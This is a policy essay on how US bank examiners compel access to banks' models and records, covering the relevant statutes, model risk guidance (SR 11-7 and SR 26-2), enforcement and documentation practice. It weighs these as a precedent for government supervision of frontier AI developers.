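# Bank Examination of Model Risk as a Precedent for Compelled Access to Frontier AI

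## Bank models, bank examiners and the proposal to examine AI companies the same way

Bank examiners are officials with legal power to inspect a bank's records, systems and staff. In the United States, they also examine the bank's statistical models. They can ask for the documents, test results and data behind a model, question the people who built it, and press the bank to fix problems. Several writers have proposed giving governments similar powers over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This access would be compelled, meaning that the law would require developers to give it. Today, outside testers mostly rely on an AI company's permission, which the company can narrow or withdraw.

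### What banks use models for, and how models go wrong

In banking, a model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and gets a probability of default. A trading desk uses models to value contracts that have no ready market price and to estimate how much it could lose on a bad day. Other models help a bank work out how much capital it needs. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Two federal agencies, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), listed these uses and many more in their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds fraud detection to the list.

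Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Suppose a bank lends $100 million and expects to earn $3 million on it after funding and running costs but before credit losses. It loses 60% of whatever it lends to borrowers who default. Using a model that predicts a 2% default rate, the bank expects credit losses of $1.2 million and a profit of $1.8 million. If 6% of the lending defaults instead, credit losses are $3.6 million and the bank loses $600,000, and it may not discover the error until the borrowers stop paying.

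A model fitted to a run of good years can produce this error. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that accompanied the joint guidance, warns that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when conditions are benign. A bank can also misuse a sound model, for example by applying a default model built on salaried borrowers to the self-employed.

Bank supervisors have reported real cases of harm from models but given few details. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, reported several instances in which bankers had relied on wrong estimates, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for profits and reputation. The agency had seen many more in which a bank escaped a large loss only by luck. It named no banks and gave no sums. The bulletin also describes how a model can be used to conceal problems. A modest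 change to the assumed volatility of interest rates can reduce a bank's estimated exposure, and so hide trading losses or a breach of the bank's own risk limits from senior managers who would never notice the change.

The main defence against model risk is validation, which checks whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The OCC set out three methods in 2000. A reviewer can examine the model's logic, compare its results with those of other models, or compare its predictions with what later happened. Bankers call the last method backtesting. It is the one that settles disputes, because a model that predicted a 2% default rate was wrong if the actual rate was 6%, even if its builders still believe the theory behind it.

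All of this depends on somebody being willing and able to object. In 2011 the agencies called this "effective challenge" and tied it to incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's approval has the wrong incentives. One who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence, and a clever, independent reviewer whom the trading desk can ignore lacks influence. The bank itself has to provide this challenge. Examiners usually review the bank's own checks before they examine any model themselves.

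### Who supervises, and under what guidance

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The OCC, a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks. States also have their own examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that they supervise about 79% of US banks, so many banks have both a state and a federal supervisor.

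These agencies both write rules and supervise banks, and the difference matters for AI. A rule covers every bank of a given kind, and the agency publishes it in advance. The capital rules in force in 2011, for instance, required certain large banks to validate the models they used to calculate capital. Supervision deals with one bank at a time and continues for as long as the bank exists. The supervisor asks for information that no rule lists, decides how serious a weakness is, and chooses whether to raise it informally or issue an order. In a statement from the OCC (2006), Comptroller John Dugan, who then headed the agency, said that the agency's examiners make the "bottom-line judgment" about a bank's models, working closely with its quantitative experts. Guidance falls between rules and supervision. It describes what the agencies regard as good practice but does not bind a bank as a rule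 would.

The OCC issued its bulletin on model validation on 30 May 2000, and five years later the FDIC (2005) still called it the primary source of formal guidance on model governance. On 4 April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced the bulletin with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7 (OCC, 2011). The joint guidance went beyond validation to cover how banks build, use and govern models. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which acts on its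 own to carry out tasks. The agencies say they excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

SR 11-7 is no longer the current American standard. The bank regulators left frontier AI out of its successor, and anyone who cites the successor as a precedent for examining that technology has to address the exclusion.

Examiners still look at banks' use of the technology despite the exclusion. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, AI suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use "super intelligence", the federal government's new official term for AI. The framework puts more weight on what a system is allowed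 to do and what would happen if it failed than on how advanced it is. A crude program that can start payments may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal papers. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also addresses only the banks that use AI systems, not the companies that train them.

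Banking's definitions also suit frontier AI poorly. Both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, such as the probability of a default, which describes an AI agent that writes and runs software less well. SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the worry about frontier AI is largely about harm to people outside the company, which may never appear in its accounts. If banking offers a useful precedent, it is in how officials obtain evidence and act on it.

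### The case for supervising AI developers

Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) starts from roughly that point. It defines supervision as oversight by officials who have strong powers to gather information and discretion over what to do with it. Officials need both, because they can't act on what they learn without discretion, and they will use wide powers badly if their information is poor.

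Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors can review internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level, evaluate new products before they reach the market, and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. To apply this to AI, a legislature would first prohibit developers from some activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Developers would then report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information about a particular system or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

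Wills favors supervision mainly because of uncertainty. Detailed rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date, and many of the gravest risks remain speculative, so a legislature that writes strict rules now may forbid the wrong things. Supervision lets the state learn while holding back. It also gives the state access to information that outsiders cannot see, including capabilities a developer has found but not announced and how the developer uses its own models internally. Wills considers supervision appropriate only where no other form of regulation can meet the objective, where supervision could meet it, and where the objective matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion.

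Those conditions are demanding, and the argument depends mostly on the middle one. It is fairly easy to believe that ordinary rules would fail for frontier AI. Whether supervision would succeed is a separate question, and the experience of banks can support the claim that it would only to the extent that AI companies resemble banks.

A more intensive version of the proposal is called dedicated continuous supervision. "Continuous" refers to the flow of information. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, meet them regularly, and occasionally undergo deeper inquiries into chosen subjects. "Dedicated" means that particular officials supervise one firm and come to know its systems, habits and people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Officials do not need to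 work in the firm's offices to do this, and British bank supervisors generally do not.

Advocates of this version note that only finance and nuclear power have it in full, and ask what those industries share. Both are too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand, and in both, things can go wrong between scheduled inspections. Predictable reporting requirements also encourage firms to comply on paper while evading the purpose, which is harder when the supervisor may ask for anything. AI developers seem to fit this description, and the point about timing is the strongest. Safety testing at AI companies has clustered around the release of new models. But a developer may use its most capable system for its own research well before any release, so an examination tied to the launch date would come too late.

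Cost is an obvious obstacle, but the industry's small size helps. Teams of this kind make sense only where failures are very expensive and there are few firms. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest supervision, while advocates count three to six American frontier AI developers.

The evidence supervisors would collect under the proposal includes logs of model outputs, the reasoning that models write out before answering, versions of models without the usual refusals and, for some purposes, direct access to a model's internals. Supervisors would mostly not examine training algorithms, which the proposal treats as commercially sensitive and of little interest. That exception looks doubtful, because how a developer rewards a model during training affects whether the model's written reasoning is good evidence.

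Supporters of both versions of the proposal admit drawbacks. Wills accepts that discretion can turn arbitrary, that firms may not know how to comply, and that overzealous supervisors could block useful innovation. Officials may also grow too deferential to an industry that can pay them far more than the state does, and whoever holds the companies' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Supporters of the continuous version add that supervisors depend on the firm to select and organise what they read, since no team of twenty can go through everything a large company produces, and that two employees can always talk privately in person. They argue that every other kind of regulation suffers more from these problems. They may be right, but a sweeping legal right to information will still give supervisors less than its wording suggests. The 2008 financial crisis also showed that supervisors who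 looked closely at each bank had neglected the risks that ran between banks.

The advocates also concede that the existence of such a regime in banking does not prove there are good reasons for it, since politics and history may explain it just as well.

The advocates' most important concession is that nobody has a measure of a frontier model's safety comparable to finance's agreed measures of risk. One of these is Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99 trading days out of 100. Advocates see the lack of such a measure for AI as a further reason for flexible supervision, since a fixed rule would need one. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Bank examiners also use risk measures to show a reluctant bank that its model failed, and others can use them to judge whether the examiner was right. Without a comparable measure, an AI supervisor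 would need more discretion but would find it harder to justify using it.

The idea has moved beyond academic papers. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has pointed to bank supervision as a model for the evaluators it admits to its offices, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), although those evaluators lack a bank supervisor's power to act. Whether a government should go further and compel access depends on the separate parts of bank examination, some of which may transfer better than others. For each part, the questions are whether officials could do the same thing at an AI company at all, how much money and skilled staff it would require, what secrets it would expose, and at what point it would stop working.

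## The legal power to demand a bank's models and data

US bank examiners' right to see a model's validation report comes from examination statutes, and the main ones do not mention models. SR 11-7 described what the report should contain but gave examiners no right to see it, so the agencies kept all of their access when they rescinded SR 11-7 in April 2026. If a government copied the guidance for AI companies but not the statutes, it would have no power to check whether the companies followed it.

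### Whom examiners can examine and what they can demand

The plainest of these statutes, 12 U.S.C. 481, covers national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* sets out the text. OCC examiners examine every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The text does not require them to suspect wrongdoing or ask a judge first. On a plain reading, the bank's affairs include a model used to decide who gets a mortgage, the data behind it, and the emails in which its builders argued about its faults.

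Similar provisions cover other banks. The U.S. Code's *§ 248. Enumerated powers* lets the Federal Reserve examine the "accounts, books, and affairs" of any bank in its system and require any statements and reports it considers necessary. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1820* lets the FDIC examine insured state banks outside that system and any bank that applies for deposit insurance. The FDIC can also make a special examination of any insured bank, whoever normally supervises it, when it needs to know the bank's condition for insurance purposes.

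Section 1820 also requires the responsible agency to carry out a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months. The limit is 18 months for banks with less than $3 billion in assets that meet several conditions, such as being well capitalised and well managed. A state examination can replace every second federal one. Agency heads must send examiners even if they oppose examination, whereas a law that only allowed officials to examine AI developers would let each new administration decide whether to do so.

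The provision on bank holding companies, the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1844*, comes closest to mentioning models. The Federal Reserve can examine a holding company and its subsidiaries to learn what risks they run and what "systems for monitoring and controlling" those risks they use, which would naturally include a model that estimates trading losses. These risks include threats to the stability of the US financial system as well as to the company and its banks. So Congress has already let examiners look beyond a firm's own solvency, as an AI supervisor would have to do. But it also requires the Federal Reserve to rely as far as possible on reports that the company has already given to other agencies.

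Under the same section, the Federal Reserve can require reports under oath. This lets it make a company write something new, rather than only examine what the company has already written down. If an AI developer had never tested a model for some dangerous ability, an examiner who asked for the test results would get nothing. A signed, sworn report would at least put on record that no test was done.

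Congress also anticipated that a bank might keep awkward facts in a sister company. Examiners can follow a bank's dealings into its affiliates as far as they need to in order to understand the relationship and its effect on the bank. A foreign bank cannot get deposit insurance for an American branch or subsidiary unless it first promises in writing to let the FDIC examine its affiliates. That promise is a condition of entry to a valuable market, and it is probably the nearest thing in these statutes to what Wills proposes for AI. (A separate statute reaches some of the banks' outside suppliers, and other provisions deal with confidentiality and legal privilege.)

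### What happens when a bank refuses

For a long time American supervisors had only drastic remedies. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo explains that the National Banking Act of 1863 let the OCC put a bank into receivership, which meant closing it, for breaking any requirement set by Congress. Closing a bank over a modest breach would often have deprived the economy of credit it needed, so the OCC sometimes held back. If a bank behaved recklessly but stayed within the statute, the OCC could demand a change but had no legal remedy if the bank ignored it. The FDIC began with a similar problem because its only remedy was to take away a bank's deposit insurance.

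In 1966 Congress let the banking agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices and remove bank officials who had broken the law or engaged in certain kinds of unsafe conduct. In 1978 it widened the removal power and added civil fines.

The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1818* sets out how an agency issues an order against a bank. Suppose a bank keeps lending based on a model of loan defaults that its own reviewers have shown to be badly wrong. The agency serves a notice of charges stating the facts and holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later, unless the bank asks for another date. If the evidence supports the charge, the agency can order the bank to stop and to take steps to correct the damage. The order takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. A bank that misses the hearing is treated as having consented to the order. The agencies can use the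 same procedure against holding companies. As a last resort, the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, though existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years.

A contested order of this kind therefore takes at least two months. That delay is tolerable for a loan book, which deteriorates slowly, but it would be a long wait if an AI developer were about to release a model. An AI statute would need a faster procedure for that case.

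Refusing access carries penalties. If a bank's affiliate turns examiners away, the bank owes up to $5,000 for each day of the refusal, and a national bank also risks forfeiting its franchise. Anyone who wilfully defies a Federal Reserve subpoena in a holding company examination commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a more serious crime, with a maximum of five years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1517* (2023). The sums are small for a large bank, since $5,000 a day comes to about $1.8 million a year, so the threats of losing the franchise and of imprisonment are stronger deterrents.

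Prosecutors have used the criminal law against a bank that obstructed its examiners. The OCC (2018) found that senior officers of Rabobank's Californian subsidiary had helped withhold information from OCC examiners during an examination that began in November 2012, and that the bank had concealed documents they had requested, in violation of section 481. The bank pleaded guilty to a felony conspiracy (Department of Justice, *Rabobank NA Pleads Guilty, Agrees to Pay Over $360 Million*). A judge later sentenced it to two years' probation and a $500,000 fine, the statutory maximum (Department of Justice, *Rabobank NA Sentenced for Conspiring to Impair, Impede, and Obstruct*).

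The OCC also took action against the bank's former general counsel, whom it accused of helping to conceal an outside firm's report on the bank's money-laundering controls. regreport.info's *OCC, citing efforts to conceal BSA deficiencies, prohibits former general counsel* (2019) reported that he accepted a lifetime ban from federally insured banks and a $50,000 penalty. A critical report by an outside reviewer is the kind of document a model examiner wants to see, though this case did not concern a statistical model. More than five years passed between the examination and the guilty plea. Because successful concealment is never prosecuted, the case can't show how common concealment is.

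### What guidance adds to the statutes

SR 11-7 supplemented these powers by giving examiners and banks a shared account of good model management, so an examiner who found no validation report could point to a published document describing one. It always had more influence than legal force. The three agencies stated jointly in 2018 that supervisory guidance does not bind banks, and each adopted a rule confirming this in 2021.

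In SR 26-2, the successor guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies went further, writing that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

The exception preserves the power to act but changes what an examiner has to show. If a bank has never validated its main credit model, for example, the examiner has to argue that lending on an unchecked model endangers this bank, given how much it lends and how far it relies on the model. Departing from SR 26-2 is not enough on its own to justify criticism. A confident examiner with good evidence can make that argument, but the bank will know that a junior one facing its lawyers may let the matter drop.

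"Unsafe or unsound" is also a vague standard. Tarullo points out that Congress has never specified how safe and sound supervisors should try to make banks, and that the agencies have not done so either. Bank supervisors at least have long experience applying the phrase to loans and reserves, while officials deciding whether an AI developer's training methods were "unsafe or unsound" would start with none.

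None of this reduces examiners' access. A footnote leaves generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, but a bank's use of those systems is still part of "all the affairs of the bank", so examiners can keep asking about it. Access could become less useful, though, because a bank that no longer fears criticism for thin records may keep thinner ones, and examiners cannot obtain documents that were never written.

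### Why banks seldom go to court

Banks can contest orders and subpoenas in court, but they seldom do, partly because they depend on their supervisors. A national bank needs its charter to operate, and few depositors would leave their savings in an ordinary bank that had lost its insurance. Banks also need supervisors' approval for many other actions, such as opening a branch or buying a rival. An agency can delay a merger because it doubts the quality of the management. Many mergers are urgent, and Tarullo observes that banks may be considerably more diligent about a supervisor's concerns around the time of an application than after an ordinary reprimand.

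Ratings add to the pressure. Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5, generally once a year, on its capital, management, liquidity and several other factors. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and has to seek approval before it changes its directors or senior managers. A bank needs an overall rating of 1 or 2 to share an owner with an investment bank. If a national bank has not satisfied the Comptroller within 120 days of receiving recommendations, the Comptroller can also publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice, and publication could weaken depositors' confidence in the bank.

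The same agency, and at the largest banks the same team, will also be asking questions next quarter and next year. A bank that won a lawsuit over one model's documentation would still need those officials' goodwill for its next acquisition, so it may hand over more than a court would order.

This is effective but somewhat troubling, because unless firms sue, courts have no occasion to clarify the outer limits of "all the affairs of the bank." An examiner's real power then depends on how much the bank needs from the agency, which is not apparent from the text of section 481.

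### The failed attempt to inspect trading firms' source code

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures and other derivatives markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, usually called Regulation AT. It would have required firms that traded futures by algorithm to store their source code and let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena, on the same terms as ordinary business records.

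Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that a government copy could leak or be hacked. They also wanted to keep the subpoena requirement, because it lets the owner of the code contest a demand before complying. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, made the same argument on due process grounds. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which officials would need either a subpoena or a "special call" authorised by the commissioners themselves. The objections continued, because a special call was still the agency's own decision. In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal.

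Two differences from banking could explain the defeat, though one case is not enough to tell which mattered. Many of the trading firms had no charter, deposit insurance or resident supervisors, so they had little to lose by fighting. The CFTC had also asked by name for what they most wanted to protect, whereas the banking statutes use general words and leave examiners to decide what they need. Both differences make it harder to compel access to AI developers, because developers depend on no bank-style supervisor and guard their training code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) at least as closely as trading firms guard their algorithms.

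### Creating similar leverage over AI developers

American officials already have some legal power over AI companies. Bullock et al. (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, reviewed the federal laws that might apply and ranked the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission as the most promising. Congress passed these laws for other purposes. An agency using one of them would have to tie its demands to that law's subject, such as defence supplies or exports, and a developer could challenge any demand outside it. These laws are therefore a poor substitute for a right to examine all of a developer's affairs.

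Wills would make developers depend on their supervisor through a statute that bans unsupervised developers from large training runs. A developer would then consent to examination because it could not otherwise carry on its business, much as a foreign bank does when it makes its promise to the FDIC.

For this to work, the ban must first catch the right companies, and computing power ("compute") is a contested test. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the objections. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more compute while answering, which a limit on training compute ignores. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in a Californian bill of that year.

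A model's total compute is also hard to define. If a developer uses one model to write training material for another, a legislature has to decide whether the compute used to produce that material counts towards the second model's total. It also has to decide how to count training runs that crash and restart, and models that continue learning after release. Each decision gives developers a new way to stay just under the threshold.

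Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold need only be a rough first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for testing every model above a certain size and restricting only those found to be dangerous. A threshold that rises over time would exempt most start-ups. The FRONTIER bill in Congress also uses a compute threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to give the government transparency and incident reports, and would also provide for independent audits and an emergency power.

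The objections to compute thresholds are weaker against Wills's proposal than against a law that regulates models one at a time, because Wills would supervise developers. Once a company had exceeded the threshold with one large model, its supervisor could ask about its smaller models too. The threshold would need to cover each important developer only once, provided the statute kept the company under supervision afterward. Lawmakers should take seriously the possibility that a company could reach the frontier using only smaller training runs and so escape supervision.

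Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute test with one based on a company's spending. Their illustrative wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A developer could not avoid the law by training smaller models or choosing a favorable way to count operations. Officials would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a "new" one, because the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it was training, storing or running.

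This approach appeals to an examiner mainly because it is broad. Some of the worst failures at an AI company might have little to do with the properties of any single model. For instance, a foreign government might steal a poorly guarded training method, a badly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system, or two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous in combination. A supervisor of the company could look into all of these, much as an OCC examiner can look into "all the affairs of the bank".

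A company might try to avoid the test by splitting its research spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking law and other fields already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with five to ten American firms at the frontier. The affiliate provisions in section 481 support them, since Congress long ago let examiners inspect a bank's affiliates and penalized the bank if an affiliate refused. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models whose makers spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer.

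Their proposal identifies the companies but deliberately leaves open what the law should require of them, with possibilities ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. If a company met the spending test and refused to answer questions, it would face whatever penalty the legislature had set, and the paper recommends none. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration as part of the legal groundwork for governing AI. In banking, a company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days of becoming a bank holding company. Registration also identifies whom officials can question, but does not by itself give the company a reason to answer.

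The two proposals fit together fairly well. A spending test could determine which companies the law covers, and Wills's conditional ban could require them to grant access to stay in business. The history of the OCC suggests that the law would also need milder penalties. Like the Comptroller in the 1860s, a supervisor that could only revoke a developer's licence would have a penalty too severe for most offences. A legislature would have to write Wills's milder measures into the statute as carefully as Congress wrote section 1818, and should probably add fines and the removal of responsible executives.

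Even this combination would give a supervisor less leverage over AI developers than examiners have over banks. The government provides deposit insurance, and depositors may leave a bank that loses it. A licence to train AI models only lifts a ban, so its value depends on the government's ability to detect and stop unlicensed training, including training abroad. A developer that lost its licence would also still have the weights of its existing models. Depositors have a prescribed transition when a bank loses its insurance, but an AI company's customers have no comparable procedure, so a supervisor might hesitate to cut them off.

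Congress could offer developers protection from state regulation in exchange for accepting examination. National banks already have similar protection. Only the courts, Congress and bodies with authority under federal law may inspect them, apart from a narrow exception for state checks on unclaimed property. The FRONTIER bill would override state AI laws in three areas, and lawmakers could limit that benefit to companies that accept examination. Requiring permission for releases could also encourage developers to cooperate, as merger approval does for banks. A developer waiting to launch a product would have a strong reason to answer questions quickly, although the supervisor would be under equally strong pressure to approve the launch.

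Developers would probably still sue early, before a long relationship with the supervisor gave them a reason not to. The fate of Regulation AT suggests that they would fight hardest over source code and weights. If a statute dealt with those separately from test results, internal records and staff interviews, the supervisor could lose access to the code and weights and still have a good deal to examine.

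## What banks record about their models and how examiners go through it

A right to see "all the affairs of the bank" is useful only to the extent that the bank keeps records. Large American banks documented their models extensively between 2011 and 2026 because SR 11-7 described the records supervisors hoped to find. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, banks invested heavily in documentation and regular validation as a result.

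### The file on a model

A bank's inventory lists every model that it uses, is building or has recently retired. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks in SR 11-7 to make one person or unit responsible for a firm-wide inventory. Each entry covers the model's purpose, the products it serves, its inputs and outputs, and any limits on its use. It also lists the people who built and validated the model and the dates of past and planned validations.

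The OCC's 2021 handbook *Model Risk Management*, which told examiners how to inspect these records, had a longer list. It included the model's version number, its risk rating, any unresolved problems and whether an outside company built it. It also included "overlays", which are manual adjustments to a model's results, and exceptions to the bank's own policies, such as permission to use a model before it has been fully validated. Banks would also record whether one model's output feeds into another. For example, if a model that predicts defaults supplies figures to the model that estimates how much capital the bank needs, errors in the default figures will also affect the capital estimate.

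Each entry has a much longer file behind it. The file starts by stating what the bank built the model to do, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the bank has misused it. The builders then set out the formulas, the assumptions and why they chose this design over the alternatives. They describe where the data came from, how good it is and what it leaves out. They must also identify and justify any proxy, such as average local wages used in place of an applicant's own income.

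The file also holds the results of the builders' tests, including tests with extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. The validation report, monitoring results and a log of changes follow. For each version of the model, the log gives the reason for the change, the tests the bank ran and who approved it. The bank is also supposed to control the code so that only approved staff can change it and every change is recorded.

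Banks also record overrides. If a loan officer approves a loan that the model rejected, the bank notes the reason and later checks how the loan turned out. When overrides are frequent, or regularly do better than the model, the model probably needs rebuilding.

SR 11-7 said that a bank's documentation should allow people who had never seen a model to learn how it worked, what its limits were and which assumptions mattered most. These readers include examiners and new employees who take over a model after its builder leaves. The agencies knew that builders tend to see little value in documentation, and told banks to give builders incentives to write it.

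### How a bank validates a model

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts, and its successor, SR 26-2, keeps them. One part, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design. Reviewers read the builders' evidence, question the choice of variables and check that the data resembles the bank's customers. They also change the inputs slightly and watch the output. If a 1% cut in an applicant's income doubles the predicted chance of default, the model is probably unstable. Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions that the builders did not intend.

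Outcomes analysis consists of backtesting and other comparisons of a model's predictions with real results. Reviewers need several tests because a model can do one job well and another badly. Suppose a model predicts default rates of 1%, 2% and 3% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 2%, 4% and 6%. The model has ranked the groups correctly, so it is useful for deciding whom to turn away. But it has underestimated losses by half, which makes it dangerous for setting prices or reserves. When outcomes take years to appear, the bank watches for early signs such as missed first payments.

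Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that its input data is still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without permission, and that customers and markets have not changed too much since it was built. They may also compare its results with those of another model, such as one from a credit bureau. Agreement is weak evidence that the results are right, since both models could share the same error.

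If validation turned up serious faults, SR 11-7 told the bank to stop using the model, or to use it only under tight constraints, until someone had fixed them. Whether a bank does this depends on effective challenge, and especially on how much influence the model's critics have. The agencies suggested gauging this influence by looking for cases in which a validator's criticism had changed a model or its use. An examiner who finds hundreds of validation reports but no such case has good reason to doubt that anyone at the bank listens to the validators.

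Builders could do some of the validation themselves if an independent party then reviewed it. The bank's internal auditors checked whether validators were doing their job, but did not repeat the validation. Builders, validators and auditors inside the bank had therefore all had a chance to find any problem before an examiner arrived.

### What the agencies loosened in April 2026

SR 26-2 covers the same subjects as SR 11-7 in weaker terms.

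| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" information on all their models | Keeping this information is "common industry practice" |
| Documentation | Without it, managing model risk "will be ineffective" | It "helps to support" the management of model risk |
| Independence | Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the verdict | Quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure" |
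| Frequency | Review each model at least once a year; good practice to repeat full validation at a fixed interval | Timing varies with the model; no interval given |
| Use before validation | Acceptable where validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data, with other controls | Acceptable in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need", with other controls |

The looser documentation standard probably matters most to examiners. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies cover documentation in two sentences of the new guidance, and they no longer include the standard that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to follow its records. A bank could satisfy the new wording with records that only the model's builders understand.

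The change on independence is smaller than it looks, because the agencies had already written in 2011 that independence was not an end in itself and that they would judge it by results. Their new definition of effective challenge still requires reviewers to be independent enough to be objective. But the agencies removed the detail about how to secure that independence. Orrick's list of omissions includes separate reporting lines, suitable pay and explicit authority to challenge a model's builders. The agencies also removed their instructions on analysing overrides and checking computer code.

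Orrick reports complaints that supervisors had applied the old guidance more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially to small banks. A small lender with one simple, stable model gains little from certifying it again every year, so there was a case for loosening the guidance. But a yearly deadline also let examiners check in minutes whether a bank had met it. Without one, an examiner who thinks three years is too long between certifications has to argue that for the particular model, against bank staff who know it better.

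*Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the FDIC to the banks it supervises, says that departing from the guidance "alone" will not bring criticism. The word "alone", which the guidance itself lacks, leaves room for an examiner to cite poor records as part of a larger case.

### One examination from start to finish

The OCC's handbook explains in detail how examiners used these files. The OCC (2026) rescinded it along with SR 11-7, so it describes past practice. The OCC wrote it for examiners to adapt to each bank and told them they would seldom need every step.

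An examination began with the OCC's supervisory strategy for the bank, which set out what its examiners planned to look at, such as the models used in consumer lending. Before asking the bank for anything, the examiners read the working papers from the previous examination, the reports of the bank's auditors and management's replies to them, and lists of problems the bank had not yet fixed. They then requested the bank's policies on models, the minutes of its board and committees, and the reports managers used to track models.

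Next, the examiners asked managers what had changed since the last visit. The OCC suggested asking about staff, data, suppliers, products and markets, among other things. A bank that had replaced its head of validation and moved into a new kind of lending in the same year would deserve a closer look. The examiners used this information to set the scope of their work and decide whether they needed help from the OCC's economists.

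After that, the examiners mostly read documents. They checked that the inventory was up to date, then sampled model files and validation reports. Each file was supposed to have a complete change history, and each report was supposed to cover all three parts of validation. The examiners also questioned the builders, who had to show that their data suited the model's purpose. They could tell from the board's minutes whether directors had discussed the risks of important models or merely approved what managers presented.

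At the end, the examiners rated the amount of risk from the bank's models as low, moderate or high, and the bank's management of that risk as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. They discussed their conclusions with the official in charge of supervising the bank, then with the bank's managers, whom they could ask to commit to fixing any faults. A serious weakness became a "matter requiring attention", a written demand for correction. Finally, the examiners recommended what the OCC should examine next time.

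In nearly all of these steps, examiners assessed the bank's own checks. For backtesting, for example, the handbook told them to find out whether the bank had used suitable data and investigated the discrepancies. It did not tell them to repeat the backtest. They were to extend the examination with "verification procedures" and check matters for themselves only if serious concerns remained unresolved and could materially harm the bank.

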